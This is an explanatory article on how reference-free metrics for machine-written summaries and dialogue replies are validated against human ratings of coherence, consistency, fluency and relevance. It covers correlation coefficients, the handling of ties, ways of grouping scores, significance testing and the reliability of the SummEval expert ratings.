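# How reference-free text-generation metrics are validated against human judgements of coherence, consistency and fluency

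## What reference-free metrics are and which qualities they score

Reference-free metrics are computer programs that grade machine-written text, such as a summary of a news article or a reply in a conversation, without comparing it with a human-written reference text. Developers often need grades after every change to a system, and human raters are too slow and expensive for that. Because a program's grades are useful only if they track the opinions of human readers, metric developers test their programs against human ratings. They test one quality at a time, because a text can be well written but false, or accurate but disjointed.

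The *generated text* is the output being evaluated. The *source* is the material the system worked from, which is the article for a summary and the conversation so far for a dialogue reply, sometimes with a fact that the reply should mention. A *reference text* is a human-written model answer to the same task. An *automatic metric* takes the generated text, along with the source, the reference text or both, and returns a number. Some papers use other terms. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) calls the generated text the "hypothesis", and *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) uses "context" for everything except the generated text and the reference text.

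### Why likeness to a reference text is not enough

The best-known metrics are reference-based. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with one or more reference summaries. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the generated text's word sequences also occur in the reference text, and penalizes very short outputs. BERTScore also matches words that are similar but not identical. It uses a neural network called BERT to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and pairs words with similar embeddings, so a synonym can count as a match.

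All three measure similarity to a reference and barely account for the links between sentences. ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, gives a perfect score to a reference summary whose sentences have been shuffled. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected human ratings of machine-written news summaries and found that most metrics agreed least with expert raters on coherence. They attributed this to the metrics' reliance on matching stretches of text, which misses how one sentence depends on the one before it.

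In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how closely reference-based metrics match the expert ratings in SummEval. A score of 1 means a metric ranks summaries exactly as the experts do, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest shared word sequence, scored 0.128 for coherence and 0.105 for fluency, while BERTScore scored 0.284 and 0.193. Both did better on relevance, at about 0.31, which makes sense because a reference summary gives some indication of which content mattered.

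ROUGE's correlation with human ratings of fluency depends on how the comparison is run. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each system's scores before comparing systems, used eleven reference summaries per article and a different correlation measure, and got 0.52 for ROUGE-1 on fluency against 0.25 on coherence. The evidence that ROUGE measures coherence poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it measures fluency poorly.

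Reference texts also have faults. The standard news dataset, CNN/DailyMail, contains many reference summaries that its makers produced by joining bullet points. Expert raters gave these an average of 3.26 out of 5 for coherence. Summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article averaged 4.16, and those from the neural summariser BART averaged 4.18. A metric that measures similarity to the reference gives a system no credit for writing more coherent prose than the reference.

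The problem is worse in dialogue, because a remark has many good replies and a reference text records only one. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) answered every remark with the same string, made up of the ten most common tokens in the dataset, which include a full stop, a comma, "i" and "the". This string scored 25.6 on a word-overlap measure, 3.6 points higher than a neural model trained to hold the conversations.

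### Three families of reference-free metric

*Likelihood metrics* score a text with a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to each next word. BARTScore is based on the idea that a good summary is probable given the article, so its score is the probability that the model assigns to the summary. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) adds a written instruction that names the quality to score, so the same summary can get one score for fluency and another for relevance. Neither method needs human ratings as training data.

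*Trained evaluators* are models taught to output quality scores. To build UniEval, Zhong and colleagues damaged copies of good texts in a different way for each quality. For coherence they swapped in a sentence from a different summary; for consistency they altered details such as names and numbers; for fluency they repeated, deleted or shuffled words. The model learned to answer a yes-or-no question about each original and damaged text. UniEval needs a reference text to score a summary's relevance, so it is not entirely reference-free.

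*LLM raters* are general-purpose large language models (LLMs). A researcher gives the model the source, the generated text and a description of the quality, and the model writes a rating. This family has grown fastest. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM rater. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Most researchers still report ROUGE and BLEU alongside newer metrics.

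Another reference-free method answers the same questions from the article and from the summary, then checks that the answers agree. Such methods suit factual checks, but Ito and colleagues point out that they are hard to apply to a lack of coherence or fluency.

### What raters judge

Fabbri and colleagues asked raters to score each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and later work on summaries mostly builds on their definitions.

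**Coherence** concerns the sentences as a whole. A summary should build from one sentence to the next rather than read as "a heap of related information". One summary in the collection begins "the incident occurred on april 7 north of poland in the baltic sea" and moves on to American and Russian accounts of a plane, but the reader never learns what the incident was.

**Consistency** means that every statement in the summary follows from the source article. Raters were told to penalise invented facts. For example, one inconsistent summary, about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace, states that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover".

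**Fluency** concerns the grammar, capitalization and formatting of individual sentences. Another summary of the guard's fall contains a fluency error, the phrase "caught on camera camera camera".

**Relevance** is how well a summary selects important content. Raters marked down redundancy and padding. One example of padding is a summary about the footballer Radamel Falcao that ends by inviting the reader to click for the latest Manchester United news.

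These are the experts' average scores for the four, with a sound summary of the guard's fall for comparison:

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, sound summary | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Baltic Sea incident | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Guard, "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Guard, "camera camera camera" | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
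| Falcao, with the invitation to click | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

A summary can score well on one quality and badly on another. The "camera camera camera" summary is factually perfect but barely readable in places, while the Falcao summary has flawless sentences but a consistency score of 2.0. The qualities are not fully independent, though, since one fault can lower several scores. When summaries included links and teasers for other stories, raters lowered both consistency and relevance scores, treating this material as invented because the article did not contain it. The Falcao and Baltic Sea texts are both reference summaries.

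The qualities also differ in whether judging them requires the source article. Readers can spot fluency errors without it, but they need it to judge consistency. A metric that doesn't take the source as input may therefore score fluency reasonably well, but it can't check consistency.

### The same names for different questions

In dialogue, coherence means how well a reply fits the conversation. In the USR study, Mehri and Eskenazi had raters score whether a reply "maintains context" from 1 to 3. In one example from the instructions, a speaker who has been asked about star signs says that there is no star in their religion and asks the other speaker about theirs. The reply "i think it 's funny that the soviet union sent a spacecraft to venus" scores 1 for maintaining context, but the instructions also use it as an example of a fully natural reply, which scores 3 for naturalness. Zhong and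 colleagues later used these ratings to test UniEval and renamed "maintains context" as coherence. A table of "coherence" results can therefore cover the internal order of a summary in one row and how well a single reply fits its conversation in the next.

Papers also use different names for consistency. In a footnote, Yuan and colleagues rename SummEval's consistency as "factuality" and its relevance as "informativeness". They use "relevance" for how consistent the generated text is with its source. "Relevance" scores from their paper and the UniEval paper may therefore not be comparable, because the first may measure agreement with the article and the second choice of content.

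Fu and colleagues define each quality by a question. For consistency, in both summaries and dialogue, the question is "Is the generated text consistent in the information it provides?" *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) uses almost the same wording, and its raters judged whether a chatbot stayed consistent in its information throughout a conversation. The wording suits dialogue, where a chatbot might say it has two sisters and later say it has none. For a summary, the question is whether the text contradicts itself. The summary with the incident "caught on a manhole cover" does not contradict itself, but experts gave it 2.0 because they were checking it against the article. GPTScore has a separate question for factuality, which does concern the source. The mismatch matters less than the wording suggests, because GPTScore's calculation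 includes the article whichever question is used.

Their coherence question is also looser: how much does the text "make sense"? Each sentence of the Harry Kane summary discussed below makes some sense when read alone.

Prompts for LLM raters vary in the same way. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, list several descriptions of coherence. One defines it only as whether the text is coherent. Another requires the sentences "to fit together and sound natural", which partly describes fluency. But the definitions in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) stay close to SummEval's and treat consistency as factual correctness given the source.

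Human evaluations also use quality names inconsistently, and metrics inherit this problem through the ratings. According to *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), half of the "coherence" ratings in the surveyed papers concerned relevance, consistency or keeping to the context, and nearly half of the "fluency" ratings concerned grammaticality or naturalness. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, warn that evaluations that share a quality name can look comparable when they are not. Papers often don't say which quality a metric is meant to measure; in a sample of 50 that Yang and colleagues read by hand, only 21 to 36% of metric mentions included this information.

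### One summary, four verdicts

An example from Zhong and colleagues shows why it is useful to score the qualities separately. A system summarised an article about the footballer Harry Kane, which opens by remarking that his goal celebrations show him to be "an animated young man". In the summary's three sentences, Kane is up for two player-of-the-season awards, "has been released from the awards ceremony on Sunday" and "features in a new animation". The reference summary instead covers his 30 goals for Tottenham and a scoring debut for England.

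With the experts' ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were:

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| UniEval | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Two earlier evaluators, one quality each | none | 0.87 | none | 0.74 |

The experts found the sentences faultless but unconnected. Their four ratings average about 0.40, the same as for a summary that is mildly poor in every respect. A developer who saw only this average could not tell whether to work on grammar, facts or the order of ideas. The ROUGE-1 score of 0.44, raised by shared words such as "Harry Kane", "Tottenham", "Spurs" and "season", does not identify a particular fault either.

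UniEval's scores are close to the experts' on all four qualities, though its consistency score is too high. But Zhong and colleagues picked this example to introduce their own metric, and one chosen summary is weak evidence of how the metric scores others. Many studies lack even this much evidence. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, only 254 of the 679 papers with LLM raters explicitly compared the ratings with human ones.

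A metric's scores don't have to equal human ratings, because the two can use different scales. For the Kane summary, a version of BARTScore that uses the reference text gave −5.19 on a scale that runs from minus infinity to 0, a score no human rating will match. Validation therefore uses many texts and measures, separately for each quality, the correlation between the metric's scores and people's ratings of that quality, which is the degree to which the two rise and fall together.

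## How agreement with human ratings is calculated

The correlations quoted so far lie between 0 and 1, but a correlation coefficient can be as low as −1, when a metric's scores fall whenever people's ratings of the same texts rise. Metric developers differ in which coefficient they use and which texts they compare with which. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of text-generation metrics, reports that they also use different datasets, different significance tests and human ratings of uneven quality, which makes it hard to compare figures from different papers.

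### Three coefficients

In the formulas below, m is the metric's score for a text, h is the human rating of that text, and a bar marks the average over all n texts.

Pearson's r measures how close the texts come to a straight line on a plot of metric scores against human ratings:

r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²]

Each product in the numerator is positive when the metric and the raters both place a text above their own average, or both place it below. The denominator removes the effect of scale, so scores from 0 to 1 can correlate perfectly with ratings from 1 to 5. Pearson's r does not measure whether the scores are at the right level, so a metric that overrates every text by the same amount still gets r = 1. It drops if the relationship is curved, even when the metric ranks every text correctly. It is also sensitive to extreme values. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster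 and Freitag (2023) added one text that both the metric and the raters scored 100 to a small invented dataset and got r = 0.99, while Kendall's coefficient was 0.82.

Spearman's rho (ρ) is Pearson's r applied to ranks. The lowest score becomes 1, the next 2, and so on. If no two texts share a rank, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a text's rank in the metric's list and its rank in the raters' list. Curved relationships no longer matter, but neither do the sizes of the gaps between scores.

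Kendall's tau (τ) works with pairs of texts. For each pair, either the metric and the raters prefer the same text or they prefer different ones. The usual version, tau-b, also allows for ties:

τb = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)]

In Kendall's τ, C is the number of pairs of texts that are in the same order in the human ratings and the metric's scores, and D is the number in opposite order. Tₕ counts the pairs that tie only in the human ratings, and Tₘ those that tie only in the metric's scores. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, so τ = 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order. A pair of texts rated 1 and 5 counts the same as a pair rated 4 and 5.

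The three coefficients give different numbers for the same data, and Kendall's is usually the smallest. For UniEval's coherence scores on SummEval, the news-summary ratings described earlier, Zhong and colleagues report ρ = 0.575 and τ = 0.442. Comparing one metric's ρ with another's τ can therefore suggest a difference between the metrics that doesn't exist.

### What ties do to the result

Ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 produce many ties. In SummEval, three experts rated each summary, and the average of their ratings can take only 13 values. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, report that the share of ties is 67% for consistency, 53% for fluency and 10% for coherence. Most of the consistency and fluency ratings bunch together at the top of the scale.

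Ties in the human ratings limit how high a metric can score. If a metric puts every untied pair in the right order but, like most metrics with decimal scores, never gives two texts the same score, then D and Tₘ are 0 and τb is the square root of the share of pairs that do not tie in the human ratings. With the tie rates above, the maximum for such a metric is about 0.57 for consistency, 0.69 for fluency and 0.95 for coherence. A τb of 0.4 is much closer to the maximum for consistency than for coherence.

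Tau-b can also give a good metric and a poor one nearly the same value. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues (2023), six texts have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to the four texts that the raters scored equally. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues prefer pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly scores as equal, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second. For metrics that almost never produce ties, they search for a threshold below which a difference in score counts as a tie.

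Their argument depends on tied texts being equal in quality. They worked with machine translation, where experts had marked individual errors and most ties were between two translations with no errors. Gao and colleagues object that ties on a coarse scale such as 1 to 5 are less trustworthy, because two texts rated 4 may still differ in quality. The objection seems stronger for coherence than for consistency, because two summaries with top marks for consistency may both be free of invented facts.

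When raters give every system the same score for an article, the denominator of the formula is 0 and the correlation is undefined, whether it is Pearson, Spearman or Kendall. Researchers usually drop such articles from the average. The same thing happens when a metric gives every system the same score, so the average for a metric with coarse scores can leave out some of the hardest cases. In the translation data, a metric called Metric-X had a higher τb than another, MaTESe (0.296 against 0.281), on the 773 source segments included in MaTESe's average. But Metric-X's own average covered 1,133 segments and was 0.270, which made MaTESe appear better.

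LLM raters are especially prone to ties because they tend to answer in round numbers. In the English-to-German data, a GPT-4 rater gave equal scores to 70% of pairs, while Metric-X did so for 0.7%. Asking the model several times and averaging its answers produces finer scores. Gao and colleagues did this with up to ten answers from GPT-4-Turbo. The correlation with human ratings rose when they applied Pearson's r or Spearman's ρ to the scores of individual texts, but hardly changed when they used Kendall's τ or averaged each system's scores first.

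### Four ways to group the scores

A benchmark is a grid, with a row for each system and a column for each input, such as an article or a conversation. SummEval has 16 systems and 100 articles, hence 1,600 rated summaries. Researchers can group the cells of the grid in four ways before they calculate a correlation, and the grouping can even change the sign of the result. Here is a tiny invented grid with three systems and two articles:

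| System | People, article 1 | People, article 2 | Metric, article 1 | Metric, article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

*Within-input correlation* is the correlation between human ratings and metric scores across systems, calculated for each article and then averaged. For article 1, the ratings are 1, 2 and 3 and the scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so Pearson's r is +1. Article 2 also has an r of +1, so the average is +1.

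*System-level correlation* averages each system's scores before correlating them. The human averages for systems A, B and C are 2, 3 and 4, and the metric's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so r is again +1.

*Within-system correlation* is the correlation between human ratings and metric scores for one system's summaries across all articles, averaged over systems. System A's summaries received human ratings of 1 and 3 and metric scores of 0.7 and 0.1, so the correlation is −1. Systems B and C also have correlations of −1, so the average is −1.

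*Pooled correlation* puts all six summaries in one list. The average human rating is 3 and the average metric score is 0.5. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to −1.4, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for the human ratings and 0.58 for the metric. Pearson's r is therefore −1.4 / √(10 × 0.58), or about −0.58. Spearman's ρ for the same list is −0.41 and Kendall's τb is −0.14.

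The metric in this example ranks the systems perfectly but scores every summary of article 2 too low. A likelihood metric could have a similar problem if one article is full of unusual names, which would make any summary of it less probable.

Pooling can also produce a high correlation for a metric that cannot distinguish between systems. Suppose a metric gives 0.1 to every summary of article 1 and 0.9 to every summary of article 2, regardless of content. Its pooled r with the same human ratings is +0.77, because people happened to rate the summaries of article 2 higher. But the metric is useless for choosing between systems A, B and C, since all three get the same score, and its within-input and system-level correlations are undefined.

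The right grouping depends on what the metric is used for. Deciding which of two systems to release requires a good system-level correlation, and choosing the best of several summaries of one article requires a good within-input correlation. For finding a single system's weakest outputs, the within-system correlation is the relevant one. Applying one cut-off score to all texts, regardless of origin, requires a high pooled correlation.

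### The same grouping under several names

Unfortunately the names are not standard. The two papers that define all four groupings call them:

| Grouping | Gao and colleagues | Deutsch and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-input | Input level | Group-by-item |
| Pooled | Global level | No-grouping |
| Within-system | Item level | Group-by-system |
| System-level | System level | System-level |

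"Item" thus refers to opposite groupings in the two papers. "Summary-level" is similarly ambiguous in research on summaries. It usually means within-input, as Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) define it in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. But *UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark for LLM-written summaries, uses it for a single Pearson correlation over all texts, which is the pooled version. For dialogue, *Fusion-Eval* (2023) reports "turn-level" correlations, a name that identifies the unit of text but not the grouping.

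The same scores can have very different summary-level and system-level correlations. Zhong and colleagues reported a summary-level τ of 0.442 for UniEval's coherence scores. Fusion-Eval, which introduces a method for combining several metrics with an LLM, calculated the system-level τ from UniEval's published scores for the same benchmark and got 0.683. Fabbri and colleagues had also used the system-level form for SummEval. System-level correlations tend to be higher because averaging over 100 articles cancels out much of the error in individual scores.

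System-level correlations also rest on far fewer data points than text-level ones. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, compared three reference-based metrics with human ratings of texts from nine systems that turn database facts into sentences. At system level she had nine points, and only one of the correlations between a metric and a human rating was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a correlation that strong. At the level of individual texts every correlation was significant, but most were moderate, from 0.49 to 0.59, with one of 0.73. With some 2,000 texts, even a weak correlation can be significant.

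### Which measure separates metrics best

Three coefficients and four groupings make 12 possible measures. Gao and colleagues tested all of them on 32 metrics, including 18 setups of LLM raters, and six datasets, which cover summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and text from structured data. They split the datasets by source and by the quality being rated into 30 sets of ratings. SummEval's coherence ratings, for example, formed one set.

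No two of the 12 measures ranked the metrics in the same order on SummEval. The rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when only the coefficient did. A metric that a paper claims is the best might therefore not rank first under a different measure.

Next they tested how well each measure distinguishes between metrics. For every pair of metrics, they ran a significance test on the difference between the two correlations and recorded the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two metrics were equally good. A lower average p-value means the measure distinguishes metrics better. Pooled Pearson had the lowest average, 0.107, and system-level Kendall had the highest, 0.381.

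Stability was tested by splitting the inputs into two random halves, ranking the metrics on each half, and calculating Kendall's τ between the two rankings, repeated 1,000 times. Pooled Pearson again had the highest average τ, 0.774. System-level Spearman and Kendall had the lowest, about 0.49.

Pooled Pearson's advantage over within-input Pearson is small, though, and it partly disappears for coherence, fluency and consistency. On SummEval's coherence ratings, within-input Pearson separated metrics slightly better (0.053 against 0.064, where lower is better) and ranked them more consistently (0.901 against 0.843). The two measures were almost equal on fluency, and pooled Pearson was slightly ahead on consistency.

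Pooled correlation uses every text at once, so it has more data than system-level correlation and can find differences between metrics more easily. But some of those differences may reflect how well a metric identifies articles that are easy to summarise, as in the example of the metric that does not use the summary, and that ability does not help to choose between systems. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend beyond the tasks and qualities they tested, and they cite machine translation research in which pooled and system-level groupings could make comparisons between metrics unfair. Their results are a good reason to avoid system-level Kendall when comparing many metrics on a small benchmark, but they do not make pooled Pearson the right choice for a developer who needs to know which summarizer is better.

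### How certain a correlation is

Any reported correlation comes from a limited sample of systems and texts, and another sample would have given another number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many such samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The textbook formula for correlations, the Fisher transformation, assumes normally distributed data. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) found that neither metric scores nor human ratings of summaries generally fit that assumption. They used *bootstrapping* instead, which estimates the variation by resampling the data itself:

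1. Draw as many systems as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw articles in the same way.
3. Build a new grid of metric scores and human ratings from the systems and articles drawn.
4. Calculate the correlation on the new grid with the chosen coefficient and grouping.
5. Repeat many times, sort the results, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is the interval.

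A confidence interval for the correlation needs to account for variation in both systems and articles. Deutsch and colleagues tested this by splitting the data in half, calculating an interval on one half, and checking whether it contained the correlation from the other half. For SummEval's system-level correlations, the interval contained it 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and articles, and 70% of the time when they resampled only articles. Resampling only articles gives an interval that describes the 16 systems in the benchmark but is too narrow for new systems.

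The confidence intervals were very wide. On SummEval, the interval for the system-level τ of ROUGE-2, which counts matching two-word sequences, ran from −0.09 to 0.84. This means ROUGE-2 might rank as few as 9% or as many as 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. These figures are for relevance ratings and reference-based metrics, but the number of systems and articles is the same for every SummEval quality, so system-level results for coherence, consistency and fluency probably have wide intervals as well.

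Overlapping intervals do not prove that two metrics are equally good, because both metrics scored the same texts. A *permutation test* compares them directly:

1. Put both metrics on a common scale and calculate the difference between their correlations with the human ratings.
2. For each summary, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two metrics' scores for that summary.
3. Calculate the difference in correlations again with the shuffled scores.
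4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a larger difference than the real one.

If the two metrics were equally good, swapping their scores would make no systematic difference, so a real gap much larger than the shuffled ones is evidence that the metrics differ. Deutsch and colleagues checked this permutation test by comparing ROUGE-1 with a deliberately weakened copy that saw only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected the weakened copy more often than a bootstrap test did. Williams' test, a standard choice in machine translation, almost never detected the difference, because it has little statistical power when correlations are as low as they are for summaries.

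With this test, few metrics did reliably better than ROUGE. On SummEval and an older set of ratings, only BERTScore and QAEval, a metric that checks whether a summary answers questions drawn from the reference text, stood out at system level. Among summaries of the same input, BERTScore beat all the others, and no other metric consistently beat every version of ROUGE. On a third set of ratings, for the same news dataset, ROUGE did well and the results were less clear. The older metrics had often been published with a higher correlation than ROUGE, but without a test of whether the difference was more than chance.

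### Comparing systems that are nearly equal

Researchers who use a metric rarely compare an excellent system with a terrible one. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) changed the system-level calculation in two ways to match how metrics are used in practice.

Deutsch and colleagues first changed the number of texts. The standard correlation uses only the 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with human ratings, but researchers usually score their systems on the whole test set of 11,490. Because automatic scores are easy to produce, Deutsch and colleagues averaged each system's metric scores over all 11,490 articles and its human ratings over the 100. The confidence intervals shrank by 51% on average on SummEval and by 16% on REALSumm, another collection of ratings. The human averages remain noisy, which limits further gains.

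Deutsch and colleagues also left out pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. In the papers they surveyed, the average improvement over earlier systems was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. Among system pairs that close together, ROUGE-1's τ with human ratings was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 for all pairs. BERTScore's τ on SummEval fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest 20%. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so the closest 20% is only 24 pairs, which they warn may be too few for firm conclusions. But the drop is plausible, because much of a metric's system-level correlation comes from telling good systems from clearly bad ones.

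*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) addressed the shortage of data with a larger benchmark, RoSE, which covers 28 recent systems across three datasets, with 500 test articles or conversations in each. Instead of giving a mark from 1 to 5, raters checked which individual facts from the reference summary also appeared in the system's summary. Raters agree more easily on this, but it measures content, not coherence or fluency.

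One study used its human ratings for a power analysis. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 0.80. The procedure is to draw repeated samples of a given size from the rated texts, run the significance test on each, and count how often the result is significant. For two systems one to two ROUGE-1 points apart, 100 articles gave a power of about 0.20 and 500 articles about 0.50. Samples of 50 to 100 articles, typical for human evaluations, reached 0.80 only when the systems were more than five points apart. In the study's survey of 2022 publications, none of the 39 papers with human evaluations reported a power analysis.

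Liu and colleagues then applied the same analysis to 20 metrics, running permutation tests on the difference in system-level τ across the 190 pairs. Again, significant differences were hard to find between metrics of similar quality, though larger samples helped. Confidence intervals for the metrics' correlations were also wide, but narrowed as the number of rated articles grew.

They also repeated the test on closely matched systems. The 12 systems with CNN/DailyMail summaries make 66 pairs, which they sorted by the difference in human scores into six groups of 11. Every metric had a τ of 1.00 in the group with the largest differences. In the group with the smallest, ROUGE-1 and a GPT-4 rater both had 0.09, which means six pairs right and five wrong. That is no better than guessing, though with 11 pairs, reversing the order of one pair moves τ by 0.18. The GPT-4 rater saw the reference summary,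 so this is not a test of reference-free rating.

The kind of human rating mattered as much as the sample size. ROUGE-1 had a system-level τ of 0.84 with ratings of similarity to the reference summary, but −0.21 with ratings of how well the summary covered the article.

### Reading a reported correlation

Before relying on a correlation from a paper, a reader can ask:

- **Which coefficient is it?** Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's ρ for the same data, so the two are not comparable. If the ratings have many ties, as consistency ratings do, even an excellent metric may have a modest τb.
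- **How did the researchers group the scores?** The formula or the code is more reliable than the name, because "summary-level" can mean within-input or pooled. The grouping should also match the intended use: a system-level 0.7 is no evidence that a metric can pick the best of several summaries of one article.
- **How many texts, and how many systems?** A system-level figure from 16 systems has 16 data points, however many summaries people rated. For within-input correlations, the number of articles that dropped out because of ties matters as well.
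- **Is there a confidence interval, and does it allow for new systems as well as new texts?** If there is none, a lead of a few hundredths over another metric is weak evidence. A permutation test on the same texts would show whether it is likely to be more than chance.

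## How reliable the human ratings of summaries are

Much of the evidence for BARTScore, GPTScore and UniEval on summaries comes from one set of human judgements, the expert scores in SummEval. Those scores have weaknesses that bias the results, some against a metric and some in its favour.

### Who rated the summaries

Fabbri and colleagues randomly chose 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set and collected summaries of each from 16 systems dating from 2017 to 2019, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Some systems copy whole sentences from the article, and others write their own. Papers differ slightly on the count because the table of average scores lists 17 systems and one public copy of the data contains 1,700 summaries.

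Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts had all written about summarization, two of them in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowdworkers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to be in the United States, Britain or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks. They earned about $12 an hour. Both groups followed the same instructions and saw the article next to its summaries. Each batch of summaries included the reference summary, to give raters a common point of comparison.

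Only the three experts did a second round of rating. If an expert's score was more than two points away from a colleague's, and the other two experts were within a point of each other, that expert had to review the score. If the other two were further apart, all three reviewed their scores. The experts could see each other's first scores during this review. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the average, and they asked the experts to stay critical.

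### How much the raters agreed

The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha (α). Simple percentages mislead when one answer dominates, as Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, explain: two raters who each give the same label 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of items by luck. Alpha corrects for luck:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and researchers commonly want at least 0.8. For scores on a scale, disagreement can be the squared difference between two ratings (the "interval" version) or can depend on how far apart they are in rank (the "ordinal" version).

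Suppose two raters score three summaries, giving 5 and 5 to the first, 4 and 5 to the second, and 1 and 2 to the third. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, so their average, Dₒ, is 0.67. The average squared difference between any two of the six ratings, Dₑ, is 6.13, so α is 0.89. Now suppose the third summary is a good one and gets 5 and 4. Dₒ is still 0.67, but Dₑ falls to 0.53 and α to −0.25. The raters disagree by the same amount in both cases, but α is lower in the second because the summaries differ much less in quality.

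In SummEval, the experts at first agreed less than the crowdworkers, with an α of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts' α rose to 0.71 after a second round, partly because they revisited the scores they disagreed on most and could see what the others had written. The agreement among three experts working separately would be closer to 0.41.

Agreement also differs from one quality to another. The experts' figures for consistency, fluency and relevance below come from Haldar and Hockenmaier. The others come from Narayanan's *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026). The last column averages the experts' scores over the 17 systems in SummEval's table.

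| Quality | Experts' α | Crowdworkers' α | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.554 | 0.499 | 3.45 |
| Consistency | 0.798 | 0.506 | 4.67 |
| Fluency | 0.588 | 0.492 | 4.68 |
| Relevance | 0.398 | 0.485 | 3.81 |

The experts' agreement values for the four dimensions average 0.58, below the overall 0.71, even though they are based on the revised scores. Fabbri and colleagues used the interval version of alpha and the later papers used the ordinal one, which probably explains part of the gap. The experts agree best on consistency and worst on relevance, while the crowdworkers agree about equally on all four dimensions.

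### Scores at the top of the scale

The averages for consistency and fluency are so high that at least two-thirds of the individual scores must be 5. An average of 4.67 requires 67% fives even if every other score is a 4. A program that gave every summary a 5 would therefore match most of the experts' fluency scores, although its correlation with them would be undefined.

The bunching also means that a few systems account for most of the differences in consistency and fluency. Twelve of the 17 systems average at least 4.8 for consistency. Two are far behind, with Improve-abs, a 2018 system, at 3.27 and GPT-2, a general language model used without training on summaries, at 3.40. By SummEval's averages, these two account for about 78% of the variance between systems in consistency and about 75% in fluency, but only a quarter in coherence. A metric can therefore get a respectable Pearson correlation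 for consistency or fluency largely by giving these two systems low scores, even if it orders the rest badly. Kendall's τb has the opposite problem because of the ties described earlier.

LLM raters have also agreed poorly with experts on fluency in some studies. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored all 1,600 summaries, and both had negative agreement with the experts on fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found low or negative agreement between LLM raters and experts on fluency, but Narayanan's LLM rater had a correlation of 0.433 with the experts. These results can all be right, because an LLM rater can put summaries in roughly the same order as the experts and still have low agreement with them. For example, if it gives good summaries a 4 where experts give a 5, it loses agreement because alpha counts differences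 in level.

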